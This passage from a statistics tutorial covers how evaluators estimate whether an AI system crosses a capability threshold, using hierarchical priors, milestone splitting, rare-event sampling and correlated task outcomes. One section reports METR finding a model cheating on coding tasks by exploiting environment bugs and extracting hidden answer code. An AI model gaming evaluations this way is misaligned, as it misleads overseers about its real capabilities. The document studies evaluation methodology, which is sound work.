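| Observed frequencies | 0 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Uniform prior | 0.083 | 1.67 | 0.82 |
| Jeffreys prior | 0.045 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Hierarchical model | 0.006 | 0.13 | 0.36 |

The two fixed priors both look neutral for a single task, but they give very different answers for the suite. The hierarchical model depends less on the choice of prior because the twenty sets of failures influence the prior. It still gives each hard task a small chance of success. Here, its threshold probability matches the plug-in estimate because the hard tasks' small contributions offset slightly lower estimates for the easier ones.

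The model assumes that, before seeing any results, the evaluator has no reason to expect a higher success rate on one task than on another. If the twenty added tasks were designed to require a different skill, results on the first five may be poor evidence about them. With few tasks, the fitted distribution can also be badly wrong, and treating a and b as exactly known understates the uncertainty. A fuller analysis gives a and b their own priors. The success rates are then no longer independent, because they all depend on the same unknown a and b. The evaluator can run the recursion for many sets of rates drawn from the posterior distribution and average the results.

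Bowyer and colleagues tested a model of this kind on simulated questions grouped by varying difficulty. It was the only method in their comparison whose intervals had the right coverage at every sample size. Hierarchical models have also been useful with just five tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial comparing people using a language model with people using only the internet. The researchers fitted some models that treated the tasks separately and others that shared information between them. They chose one that shared information after checking how well each model predicted held-out results.

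A hierarchical model can also help decide where to make more attempts. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) presents a method that uses pilot attempts to estimate the mean and spread of the success rates, then allocates the remaining attempts. Kazdan and colleagues direct attempts towards the hardest tasks, because they want to predict how many tasks a system would complete at least once in hundreds or thousands of attempts. They tested their predictions against 10,000 attempts per task and found them more accurate than those of earlier methods. One earlier method, which sorted observed frequencies into bins before fitting a beta distribution, gave too much weight to success rates near zero.

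### Milestones and expert help

If a task has a success rate of 0.01, an evaluator who makes 100 attempts has a 37% chance of seeing no successes. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two ways to estimate such rates without making thousands of full attempts. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues tested both in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (2024) and found that the estimates were too low.

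The milestone method divides a task into stages that the system has to complete in order. Evaluators test each stage separately, starting the system as if it had already completed the earlier ones, and multiply the results:

P(success) = P(M_1) × P(M_2 | M_1) × … × P(M_n | M_(n−1)).

For example, a task with a success rate of 0.01 might consist of two stages that the system completes with probability 0.1 each. With 100 attempts at each stage, the variance of the estimated success rate is about one fifth of the variance from 100 full attempts, and an estimate of exactly zero becomes very unlikely. The total work can be similar because each attempt covers only part of the task.

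The expert best-of-N method estimates success rates on tasks that the system cannot complete alone. At each step, the system generates N possible continuations, and software ranks them from most to least probable. A human expert selects the first one that seems to make progress. If the selected continuation is number i on the list, the method multiplies the estimated success rate by 1/(i(i + 1)). Choosing the top-ranked continuation halves the estimate, and choosing the third divides it by 12.

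Højmark and colleagues applied both methods to ten tasks, most of them from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. They used GPT-4o and, for easier tasks, GPT-3.5. For comparison, they ran 100 full attempts at each task and graded them in two ways. Strict grading required a correct answer at every milestone in the right order, while outcome grading required only a correct final answer. The table shows five of the tasks.

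| Task | Outcome grading | Strict grading | Milestone estimate | Best-of-N estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modifying a program twice | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| Collatz sequence | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| Scavenger hunt through folders | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.004 |
| Quantity of freon | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.002 |
| Repeated doubling | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.004 |

The milestone method's 97.5% confidence intervals contained the measured success rate for nine of the ten tasks under strict grading, but for only three under outcome grading. The milestone estimate was below the outcome-graded rate on all ten tasks because the method does not count attempts that reach the right final answer without getting every milestone right. On the scavenger hunt, these made up a third of all attempts.

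The measured rates are also uncertain, because they come from only 100 attempts each. On two of the seven tasks, the measured rate was less than 0.02 above the interval, which is well within the sampling error. Sampling error is too small to explain the differences of more than 0.3 on the scavenger hunt and the freon task. These tasks were also chosen because their steps depend on one another. The researchers expect the bias to be greater for realistic work such as debugging a large program, where there may be several sensible places to start.

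The best-of-N estimates were too low on all ten tasks and showed little relation to the measured rates. The method multiplies the estimate by at most one half at every step, however easy the step is. In the doubling task, the system repeatedly doubles a number and submits the result. Choosing the first continuation at each of eight steps would give (1/2)^8 ≈ 0.004, the same as the method's estimate for a task that the system completed in 96% of attempts. The estimates were too low even though Højmark and colleagues left failed runs out of the average, which would tend to raise them.

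Underestimating success rates is more dangerous than overestimating them when assessing a capability threshold. An underestimate for any task can only lower the calculated probability of reaching the threshold, so a system could appear safely below a threshold that it is likely to reach.

### Later methods for rare successes

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces the idea behind milestones to multilevel splitting, a technique from the early 1950s that estimates a rare event's probability from a series of more common intermediate events. The paper's method for certifying the risk from AI agents excludes alternative routes and skipped milestones. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) also measures success stage by stage, along a fixed path on which every stage is required. It specifies what information the system has and how much of its budget remains at each starting point. This makes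 the stage results easier to interpret but does not account for other routes.

Importance sampling is a sounder version of the idea behind expert best-of-N. The evaluator samples from a modified process in which the rare event happens more often, then multiplies each result by the ratio of its probability under the original process to its probability under the modified one. The factor 1/(i(i + 1)) is only a rough substitute for this ratio. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) calculates the ratio itself. The method changes a language model's weights to make an event more likely, samples from the changed model, and compares the probabilities that the original and changed models assign to each output.

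The method was tested on more than 300 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion. For one family of events with probabilities below one in ten million, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. Individual estimates could still be far off. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller of two models, the 95th-percentile error averaged a factor of about 16.

The method requires access to the model's weights and a training signal that indicates progress towards the event. Yang and colleagues used models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, far smaller than the systems that developers test against capability thresholds. Long tasks are also difficult because small differences between the two models accumulate with every word, and a few results can determine most of the estimate.

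Other researchers extrapolate from more common behaviour. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses the most dangerous queries in a test set to predict how often even more dangerous ones will occur after release. Its forecasts worked for behaviour that had not appeared in the evaluation, but they depended strongly on the assumed shape of the distribution's tail. Assuming a log-normal distribution led to severe underestimates.

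Such small probabilities matter when a system gets millions of attempts or when a single success would be disastrous. They hardly change the probability of reaching a threshold of three completed tasks in one run. Adding a task with a one-in-a-million success rate to the running example would raise the threshold probability by about 0.0000004.

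## What it means for tasks to be independent

Almost every threshold probability so far came from multiplying success rates and failure rates, which gives the right answer only if the tasks are independent. The outcomes X_1, …, X_n are independent if the probability of every pattern of successes and failures x_1, …, x_n is the product of the separate probabilities:

P(X_1 = x_1, …, X_n = x_n) = P(X_1 = x_1) × … × P(X_n = x_n).

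Two tasks are independent if the system completes the second with the same probability whether it completed or failed the first. The tasks in the running example have success rates of 0.6 and 0.4. If they are independent, the system's chance of completing the harder task is 0.4 whether or not it completed the easier one, so it completes both in 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% of runs.

Tasks can be independent in pairs without all being independent together. Suppose a system completes each of three tasks half the time, and completes the third exactly when its results on the other two match. Any two of these tasks are independent, but the score (the number of tasks completed) is 3 in a quarter of runs and 1 in the rest. The system therefore scores at least 2 in a quarter of runs, compared with half if all three tasks were independent together. The variance of the score is 0.75 in both cases, so comparing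 variances would not detect the difference.

### One system or many

Whether tasks are independent depends on what the evaluator holds fixed. Each success rate applies to one system under fixed testing conditions, which include the prompt, tools, resource limits and scoring rule. Given these rates, the recursion requires only that success on one task does not change the chance of success on another in the same run. If it does, the tasks have a run-to-run correlation.

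Tasks can be independent for each system even though systems that are good at one task tend to be good at others. Suppose a strong system completes tasks A and B with probability 0.9 each, a weak system completes them with probability 0.1 each, and the tasks are independent for both systems. An evaluator picks one of the systems at random without knowing which. If it completes A, it is probably the strong one, so the evaluator should estimate its chance of completing B as 0.82. If it fails A, the estimate should be 0.18. But once the evaluator knows which system it is, the result on A provides no further information about B.

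Run-to-run correlation can also occur without cross-model correlation. If ten equally capable systems each lose their internet connection in some runs, each system's failures will tend to fall in those runs, but there are no differences in ability to produce cross-model correlation. A leaderboard on which the same models lead on every task therefore can't show whether any one model's successes tend to come in the same runs.

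### Ability and difficulty in the Rasch model

Educational testing has the same problem. In a class, a correct answer to one question suggests that the student is able, which raises the expected result on the next question. *Critical Values for Yen's Q3* (Christensen, Makransky and Horton, 2017) uses this to explain why test questions are not independent in the ordinary sense.

The simplest model in item response theory is the Rasch model, which gives each test-taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty b_i. The probability of a correct answer is

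P(X_i = 1 | θ) = exp(θ − b_i) / (1 + exp(θ − b_i)).

If ability equals difficulty, the probability of success is one half. The odds of success, p/(1 − p), are exp(θ − b_i), so an increase in ability multiplies the odds on every question by the same factor. If the system in the running example has an ability of 0, its success rates correspond to difficulties of about −2.20, −0.41, 0.41, 1.39 and 2.20.

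The theory's assumption that answers are independent at a given ability is called local independence:

P(X_1 = x_1, …, X_n = x_n | θ) = ∏ P(X_i = x_i | θ).

The number of correct answers at a given ability therefore has a Poisson-binomial distribution (González, Wiberg and von Davier, 2016, *A Note on the Poisson’s Binomial Distribution in Item Response Theory*).

### Forecasting the score of an untested system

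Cross-model correlation matters when an evaluator has to forecast the score of an untested system. The system may be stronger or weaker than expected, which would raise or lower all its success rates together. For example, the evaluator might think the new system will probably resemble the one in the running example, but that its odds of success on every task might be three times as high or only a third as high.

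| Ability | Probability | Success rates | Expected score | Probability of completing at least three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.25 | 0.75, 0.33, 0.18, 0.08, 0.04 | 1.38 | 0.08 |
| Middle | 0.50 | 0.90, 0.60, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 | 2.20 | 0.36 |
| High | 0.25 | 0.96, 0.82, 0.67, 0.43, 0.25 | 3.13 | 0.76 |

The forecast is the weighted average of the last column, 0.39. The score now has a mixture of three Poisson-binomial distributions. For a continuous range of abilities with density g(θ), the average becomes an integral:

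P(S ≥ k) = ∫ P(S ≥ k | θ) g(θ) dθ.

Averaging the success rates before running the recursion changes the result to 0.37, because it treats the tasks as independent. The tasks are not independent in this forecast, because all five rates depend on the same unknown ability. Learning that the system had completed the hardest task would raise its forecast chance on the second hardest from 0.23 to 0.31. Using only the average rates works when the uncertainty about each task is unrelated to the uncertainty about the others.

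The 0.39 forecast describes the forecaster's knowledge; none of the three possible systems reaches the threshold in 39% of its runs. If testing shows that the new system has the high ability, the evaluator can replace the mixture with the success rates in the last row, which raises the forecast for a new run to 0.76.

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) also averages over an uncertain success rate. It defines reliability as the probability that a model completes all of its next n tasks, drawn at random from those its users would give it.

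The researchers' model treats some skills as related and others as separate. Results on Python tasks change the estimate for C++ tasks, but results on coding don't change the estimate for legal work. This describes how an evaluator updates estimates after seeing a result, and doesn't mean that an AI model's Python and C++ successes occur in the same runs. Separating coding from law is also questionable in a forecast, because if stronger AI models tend to be better at both, poor coding results should lower the estimate for legal work too.

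### How often a cut score misclassifies

Examination boards use the same mixture to find out how far they can trust a pass mark, or cut score. One measure is classification consistency, the probability that a person would get the same result on two equivalent versions of a test. If a person with ability θ passes with probability p, the two results agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

In *Using Procedure Based on Item Response Theory to Evaluate Classification Consistency Indices*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2017) averaged this quantity over the abilities of 2,000 simulated test-takers on a 24-question test worth 40 points. With normally distributed ability and one cut score, about 83% of test-takers would get the same result twice. With two cut scores, which sort people into three groups, the figure fell to 67%. Consistency was lowest for people whose ability was close to a cut score.

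For the five tasks and a threshold of three, consistency is 54% for the middle system in the forecast, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The average over all three possible systems is 64%.

A consistent classification can still be wrong, since a test that everybody passes is perfectly consistent. *The accuracy and consistency of mastery for each content domain*, a study of methods for scoring examinations, measures accuracy as the share of test-takers whose observed result matches their true level. For the forecast, we can define a system as truly above the threshold if its expected score is at least 3, which only the high-ability system achieves.

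| | Scores at least 3 | Scores below 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Truly above the threshold | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Truly below the threshold | 0.20 | 0.55 |

A single run misclassifies the system 26% of the time. A system that reaches the threshold is slightly more likely than not to be truly below it, mainly because middle ability is twice as probable as high ability and a system with middle ability reaches a score of 3 fairly often. These figures depend on the tasks and on the forecaster's assumptions about ability. They also require local independence, without which the probabilities for each ability level would be wrong.

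### Questions that share a passage

Local independence often fails when several questions refer to the same text. A student who misunderstands a reading passage will probably get several of its questions wrong, even if they are generally a good reader. Five questions about one passage therefore provide less information than five about separate passages. *A Novel and Highly Effective Bayesian Sampling Algorithm* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) explains that an analysis that ignores this dependence overestimates how precisely the test measures ability.

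Christensen and colleagues describe other causes of dependence. One answer may logically determine another, as when a health questionnaire includes questions about whether a patient can walk one mile and whether they can walk several. Two questions may also be nearly the same but worded differently, or a test may measure several skills that a single ability score can't represent.

A common way to model dependence between questions about the same passage is to add a term η for each combination of test-taker and passage. In the Rasch model, the log-odds of a correct answer become θ − b_i + η, where θ is the test-taker's ability and b_i is the question's difficulty. The variance of η measures the dependence, and if it is zero, the questions are locally independent. Suppose ability equals difficulty on two questions about the same passage, and η is equally likely to triple the odds or divide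 them by three. The test-taker then has the same success rate on both questions, either 0.75 or 0.25. The average success rate on each question is still 0.5, but the probability of answering both correctly is 0.31, compared with 0.25 if η were always zero.

For an AI system, it matters whether η changes between runs. Suppose two tasks involve the same database software, and one model knows that software unusually well. If this knowledge is the same in every run, it is part of the model's success rates on the two tasks, and the Poisson-binomial calculation for that model remains correct. Local independence is violated only in the sense that one general ability score can't predict both rates. But if the model reads the software's manual once at the start of each run and sometimes misreads it, its chances of success on both tasks drop in the same runs, and the calculation is wrong.

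Studies that fit these models to many AI systems therefore address a different question than an evaluator of a single system does. *The Masked Advantage* (2026), which tests models' cultural knowledge in several languages, explicitly assumes local independence. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) checked the assumption on several benchmarks and found noticeable leftover correlation in only a small share of question pairs. That result supports using a single ability score, but it does not show that one model's successes are independent within a run.

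### What makes successes cluster within a run

An evaluator can check a possible cause of run-to-run correlation by asking how the result on one task would change the prediction for another in the same run. The table shows this for the two tasks with success rates of 0.6 and 0.4. These overall rates are the same in every row.

| Situation | Chance on second task after success on first | Chance on second task after failure on first | Probability of completing both |
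|---|---|---|---|
| Independent tasks | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Connection fails for a whole run | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Prompt chosen once per run | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Useful notes carried to the second task | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Shared budget, successes expensive | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.12 |

**Tool failures.** In the second row, the internet connection is down in 10% of runs, and the system then fails every task. In the other runs, the tasks are independent, with success rates of 0.67 and 0.44. A quarter of failures on the first task happen because the connection is down, so a failure there makes failure on the second task more likely. If the connection instead failed separately for each task, with the same 10% probability, the overall success rates would be unchanged and the tasks would be independent.

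Infrastructure problems can affect tasks separately or together. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that up to 6% of tasks failed because of errors in its computing cluster during tests on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Many of these failures came from strict memory limits, which shut down a task's container (its isolated computing environment) as soon as it exceeded them. Only the task in that container fails, so this lowers success rates without necessarily making the tasks' results dependent on one another. Anthropic has also noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because its models respond more slowly when traffic is heavy, though it has not measured the effect. Slow responses could affect every task in a run during a busy hour. Anthropic recommends running evaluations at several times of day and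 on several days.

In the same experiments, the difference between the tightest and the most generous resource limits was 6 percentage points. These limits cause correlation only if they vary between runs. If every run uses the same limits, they are part of the fixed testing conditions.

**Prompts and agent programs.** An AI agent consists of a model and a program that gives it instructions and tools. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that an evaluation of an agent tests the two together. In the third row of the table, the evaluator picks one of two prompts at random for each run. The better prompt gives success rates of 0.8 and 0.6 on the two tasks, and the worse one gives 0.4 and 0.2. Success on the first task suggests that the run has the better prompt, which raises the chance of success on the second.

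The correlation disappears if the evaluator always uses the same prompt or picks a new one at random for each task. It becomes negative if each prompt suits a different task. If the two tasks have success rates of 0.8 and 0.2 under one prompt, and 0.4 and 0.6 under the other, their overall rates are again 0.6 and 0.4, but the system completes both in only 20% of runs.

**Memory.** In the fourth row, the system saves a password when it completes the first task, and the password helps with the second. Saved material makes the tasks dependent only if it differs according to the first result. If the system saved the same useful list of machines whether or not it succeeded, its success rate on the second task would rise by the same amount either way, and the tasks would remain independent. The evaluator would still have to measure the second task's success rate with the list available, because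 testing that task alone would give too low a rate.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues avoid the problem by starting each task in a new session with no memory of earlier ones. They treat a series of related prompts with a single goal as one task, so dependence between those prompts does not matter. Their model does not cover agents whose memory or tools connect one task to the next. A new session doesn't repair a broken connection or undo changes to a shared server, so the evaluator also has to reset the environment.

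In the last row, both tasks draw on one computing budget. The system gives up early when it is failing, but a successful attempt uses most of the budget. Success on the first task therefore leaves little for the second, so success on one is negatively correlated with success on the other.

When tasks share a budget, the sign of the correlation between their outcomes depends on whether successes or failures use more of it. If the system either solves a task quickly or keeps trying until it has nearly exhausted the budget, a success leaves more for the next task than a failure does, so the correlation is positive. Giving each task its own budget removes this source of correlation, whether positive or negative. But if those separate budgets are larger in some runs than in others, successes cluster in the runs with larger budgets.

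### A scoring rule that applies to every task

A change in the scoring rule can also raise or lower every success rate at once, but it does not by itself make the tasks correlated. Each task has its own success rate under each rule, and the tasks may be independent under all of the rules. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues define reliability relative to a stated definition of failure, and a threshold probability likewise applies only under a stated scoring rule.

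METR (2026) faced such a choice in June 2026, when it tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of agent program. It counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a method the task did not allow. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

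The running example shows how the treatment of such attempts affects a threshold probability. Suppose the system cheats successfully in half of its attempts at each of the two hardest tasks, and completes them honestly with the original probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1. The table compares METR's estimates with the results for this example.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol | Probability of completing at least three of the five tasks |
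|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) | 0.36 |
| Discard | 71 hours (95% interval 13 to 11,400) | 0.49 |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | 0.76 |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it did not consider any of the three estimates robust. Discarding the cheating attempts left it with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. Discarding them also assumes that the model would otherwise have done as well on those attempts as on the ones where it did not cheat, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when it is stuck.

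The three probabilities in the last column all assume independent tasks. They differ because each row uses a different definition of success, so more runs would not bring them closer together. An evaluator has to choose the definition that fits the capability in question. An attempt that steals the expected answer should not count toward a threshold for writing reliable software, but the exploit may be evidence of the capability if the threshold is about breaking out of a restricted environment.

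Scoring causes correlation between task outcomes in the same run only when something about the scoring varies between runs. If a strict reviewer grades some runs and a lenient reviewer grades others, successes will cluster in the lenient reviewer's runs. Cheating can have the same effect. METR believes the prompts in the agent program and the exact task wording can influence how often a model cheats. If cheating counts as success and the evaluator picks a new prompt for each run, a prompt that encourages cheating can raise the success rate on many tasks in the same run.

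## How correlation changes the threshold probability

If a system completes an average of 16 out of 40 equally difficult tasks, and the tasks are independent, it completes at least half of them in 13% of runs. If every pair of tasks has a correlation of 0.1, that rises to about 30%. The success rates and the expected score are the same in both cases, but positive correlation spreads the scores more widely around their average, so more runs reach the threshold of 20.

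### The variance of a correlated score

The score's distance from its average is the sum of the differences X_i − p_i. Squaring this sum gives one square for each task and a cross-product for each pair of tasks. The squares average p_i(1 − p_i), as they do for independent tasks. The average cross-product of two tasks is their covariance,

Cov(X_i, X_j) = P(X_i = 1 and X_j = 1) − p_i p_j,

which is how much more often the system completes both tasks than it would if they were independent. Each pair appears twice in the square of the sum, so the variance is

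σ² = Σ p_i(1 − p_i) + 2 Σ_{i<j} Cov(X_i, X_j).

The correlation ρ of two tasks is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. If all n tasks have the same success rate p and every pair has the same correlation, each covariance is ρp(1 − p). There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which gives

σ² = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

For 40 tasks with a success rate of 0.4, the variance of the score is 9.6 if the tasks are independent. A correlation of 0.1 between each pair of tasks multiplies the variance by 1 + 39 × 0.1 = 4.9, to 47.04, and raises the standard deviation from 3.1 to 6.9. With the continuity correction, a threshold of 20 is 0.51 standard deviations above the expected score of 16 instead of 1.13, so the normal approximation to the probability of reaching it rises from 0.13 to 0.30.

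A correlation of 0.1 has such a large effect because 40 tasks form 780 pairs. The effect is greater in larger suites. At the same correlation, a system with a success rate of 0.45 completes at least 500 of 1,000 tasks in about 38% of runs, compared with under 0.1% if the tasks are independent. The standard deviation of the share completed never falls below √(ρp(1 − p)), which is about 0.16 here, however many tasks the evaluator adds. Banks face the same limit with loans that depend on the same economy. Frey and McNeil (2003), in *Dependent Defaults in Models of Portfolio Credit Risk*, show that if defaults depend on one common factor, a large portfolio gains no further diversification from growing.

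Extra runs reduce this spread if the conditions that cause the correlation vary independently from run to run. For the 40 tasks with a correlation of 0.1, the average score over ten runs has a 0.03 probability of reaching 20, compared with 0.30 for the score from a single run.

### Good and bad runs in the running example

Suppose testing conditions are good in half of all runs and bad in the rest, perhaps because a server is sometimes slow. Every success rate in the running example is 0.1 higher in good runs and 0.1 lower in bad runs, so the overall rates are still 0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1.

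Within each kind of run the tasks are independent, so the usual recursion applies to each kind separately. In good runs the rates are 1, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the system completes at least three tasks with probability 0.579 and at least four with probability 0.184. In bad runs the rates are 0.8, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0. The system then completes at least three tasks with probability 0.163. It can complete four only by succeeding on every task except the impossible one, which has probability 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.012. The overall probabilities are the averages:

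P(S ≥ 3) = (0.579 + 0.163)/2 = 0.371

P(S ≥ 4) = (0.184 + 0.012)/2 = 0.098.

The two rates in any pair are either both 0.1 above their averages or both 0.1 below, so each pair has a covariance of 0.1² = 0.01. The ten pairs add 2 × 10 × 0.01 = 0.2 to the variance, which rises from 0.82 to 1.02.

In a more extreme case, a random number U between 0 and 1, drawn once per run, decides all five tasks. The system completes every task whose success rate is above U. If U is 0.35, for instance, it completes the three easiest tasks and fails the other two. It never completes a hard task while failing an easier one, so it completes at least three tasks exactly when it completes the third easiest, which has probability 0.4.

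| Tasks completed | Independent | Good and bad runs | One common draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 0.983 | 0.969 | 0.9 |
| At least 2 | 0.784 | 0.752 | 0.6 |
| At least 3 | 0.359 | 0.371 | 0.4 |
| At least 4 | 0.070 | 0.098 | 0.2 |
| All 5 | 0.0043 | 0.0105 | 0.1 |
| Variance | 0.82 | 1.02 | 2.16 |

At a threshold of three tasks, even the common draw only raises the probability from 0.36 to 0.40. But it nearly triples the probability of completing at least four tasks and makes completing all five 23 times as likely. An evaluator who checked only the threshold of three might wrongly conclude that correlation hardly matters.

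### The direction of the error

Positive correlation usually raises the threshold probability when the expected score is well below the threshold and lowers it when the expected score is well above. This is because correlation widens the spread of scores, so more runs are good enough for a weak system to reach the threshold or bad enough for a strong system to miss it. The table shows both effects for 40 tasks with a success rate of 0.4. Its last column uses the beta-binomial distribution, a model of correlated tasks described below.

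| Threshold (expected score 16) | Independent | Correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.984 | 0.814 |
| 16 | 0.560 | 0.508 |
| 20 | 0.130 | 0.305 |
| 25 | 0.003 | 0.121 |

For equally difficult tasks that share a varying success rate, the direction follows from the shape of a curve. Let q be the success rate in a particular run and f(q) the probability of completing at least k of the n tasks in that run. The slope of f is proportional to

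q^(k−1) (1 − q)^(n−k),

which increases until q reaches (k − 1)/(n − 1) and then decreases. Below that point f is convex, so varying q around its average raises the average of f. Above that point f is concave, and the same variation lowers it. For a threshold of 20 out of 40, the turning point is 19/39, or about 0.49. If the success rate stays below 0.49 in every run, variation can only help the system reach the threshold. Close to the turning point, f is nearly straight and the effect is small. This is also roughly why a threshold of three hardly reacts in the running example, since the turning point for three of five tasks is 0.5 and the average success rate is 0.44.

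The function f is convex everywhere when the threshold is all n tasks, and concave everywhere when it is one task. So a shared success rate that varies between runs always makes complete success and complete failure more likely.

A majority vote is a threshold rule, and if many independent voters are each right more often than not, the majority is almost certainly right. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) describes Ladha's 1992 work on how well this holds when votes are correlated. Under broad conditions, the majority can still be more accurate than a single voter, but its advantage shrinks as the correlation grows, and strong correlation can keep its accuracy from approaching certainty however many people vote.

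Correlation can make the system with the higher success rate less likely to reach a threshold. Suppose systems A and B each attempt 40 tasks. A has a success rate of 0.4 and independent outcomes, while B has a success rate of 0.6 and outcomes with a correlation of 0.1. B is far more likely to complete at least 20 tasks, with probability 0.74 against 0.13. But A is slightly more likely to complete at least ten, with probability 0.984 against 0.980, because correlation makes very bad runs more common for B. Palaisti (2026), in *Portfolio-Size Constraints on Default Correlation*, proves that in a broad class of models with a shared success rate, B is at least as likely as A to reach every threshold if and only if B is no more likely to fail all the tasks and no less likely to complete them all.

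Assuming that task outcomes are independent is more dangerous when the expected score is well below the capability threshold, because the evaluator will then usually underestimate how often the system reaches it.

### Bounds when the dependence is unknown

If an evaluator knows the five success rates in the running example but not how the tasks depend on one another, the probability of completing at least three tasks could be anything from 0.067 to 0.65.

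The upper limit comes from setting aside the easiest task. A run with at least three successes has at least two among the other four tasks. The system completes 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.3 of those four on average, and the runs that reach the threshold contribute at least 2 × P(S ≥ 3) to this average. Therefore

P(S ≥ 3) ≤ 1.3/2 = 0.65.

The same argument works with any number m of the easiest tasks set aside, as long as m is less than the threshold k. The threshold probability is then at most the sum of the remaining success rates divided by k − m. Here, setting aside no tasks gives a limit of 0.73 and setting aside two gives 0.70, so setting aside one gives the lowest limit.

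The following pattern reaches the limit exactly.

| Share of runs | Success rates of the tasks completed |
|---|---|
| 35% | 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 |
| 15% | 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 |
| 10% | 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 |
| 5% | 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 |
| 25% | 0.9 only |
| 10% | None |

Each task has the correct overall success rate, and the system reaches the threshold of three completed tasks in 65% of runs. It never completes more than three, so every success in those runs is needed to reach the threshold.

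The score is at most 2 in a run that misses the threshold and at most 5 in one that reaches it. The expected score of 2.2 is therefore at most 2 + 3 × P(S ≥ 3), which gives the lower limit P(S ≥ 3) ≥ 0.2/3 ≈ 0.067. A system attains this limit if it completes all five tasks in one run out of fifteen and exactly two in every other run. We can construct such a system by subtracting 1/15 from each success rate and laying the remainders end to end around a circle of circumference 14/15. They go around exactly twice, and none is long enough to overlap itself, so each point on the circle is covered by two different tasks. Choosing a point at random for each of the other runs, and completing the two tasks that cover it, gives every task its required success rate.

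| Tasks completed | Lowest possible | Independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 0.9 | 0.983 | 1 |
| At least 2 | 0.5 | 0.784 | 1 |
| At least 3 | 0.067 | 0.359 | 0.65 |
| At least 4 | 0 | 0.070 | 0.3 |
| All 5 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.1 |

The common draw has the largest variance possible with these success rates, but it gives a threshold probability of only 0.4 for three tasks. The strongest positive correlation therefore doesn't give the highest probability.

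Bounds of this kind come from work on combining hypothesis tests. Rüger (1978), in *Das maximale signifikanzniveau des Tests*, considered a rule that rejects a hypothesis when at least k of n tests reject it, and looked for the highest possible probability that the rule rejects a true hypothesis. If each test rejects a true hypothesis with probability p, this maximum is the smaller of np/k and 1. Hart and Weiss, in *Significance Levels for Multiple Tests*, prove a more general bound and show that some joint distribution always attains it.

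A computer can find such limits by linear programming, which maximises a sum subject to linear constraints. The unknowns are the probabilities of all 32 patterns of success and failure, which must add up to 1 and reproduce the five success rates. *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* (Ramachandra and Natarajan, 2020) describes a version that also fixes how often the system completes both tasks in each pair. The number of unknowns doubles with each new task, so larger suites need shortcuts.

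Even if every pair of tasks in the running example is independent, which makes the variance 0.82, the threshold probability may differ from 0.359. For a whole-number score S, (S − 1)(S − 2)/2 is never negative, and it is at least 1 whenever S is at least 3. Its average is therefore an upper bound on the threshold probability. This bound depends only on the mean and variance of the score, and here it is 0.53. Ramachandra and Natarajan include it among several bounds that use only pairwise information, and point out that none of them is the best possible in general.

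### An expected score equal to the threshold

For independent tasks, an expected score equal to the threshold guarantees that the system reaches it in more than half of all runs. Correlated tasks carry no such guarantee. Suppose a system completes all five tasks in one third of runs and two randomly chosen tasks in the other two thirds. Its expected score is

5 × 1/3 + 2 × 2/3 = 3,

but it reaches a threshold of three in only a third of runs. Each task has a success rate of 0.6, and independent tasks with that rate would reach the threshold with probability 0.68. The correlation in this example is only 1/6 for each pair.

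The guarantee weakens further as the suite grows. With n tasks and an expected score equal to the threshold k, the threshold probability can be as low as 1/(n − k + 1), which is about 2% for a threshold of 50 out of 100. A system can also be likely to reach a threshold above its expected score. For example, a system that completes three random tasks out of five in two thirds of runs and none in the rest has an expected score of 2, but it reaches a threshold of three 67% of the time. If the tasks were independent with the same success rate of 0.4, it would do so 32% of the time.

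Examples like these are easy to construct because equal success rates restrict only the mean of the score. *Model Risk in Credit Risk* (Fontana, Luciano and Semeraro, 2019) proves that any distribution of the score with mean np can arise from n tasks with success rate p. Such a distribution can be produced by drawing a score from it and then choosing that many tasks at random to succeed. Every task is equally likely to be chosen, so each has success rate p.

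### The beta-binomial and one-factor normal models

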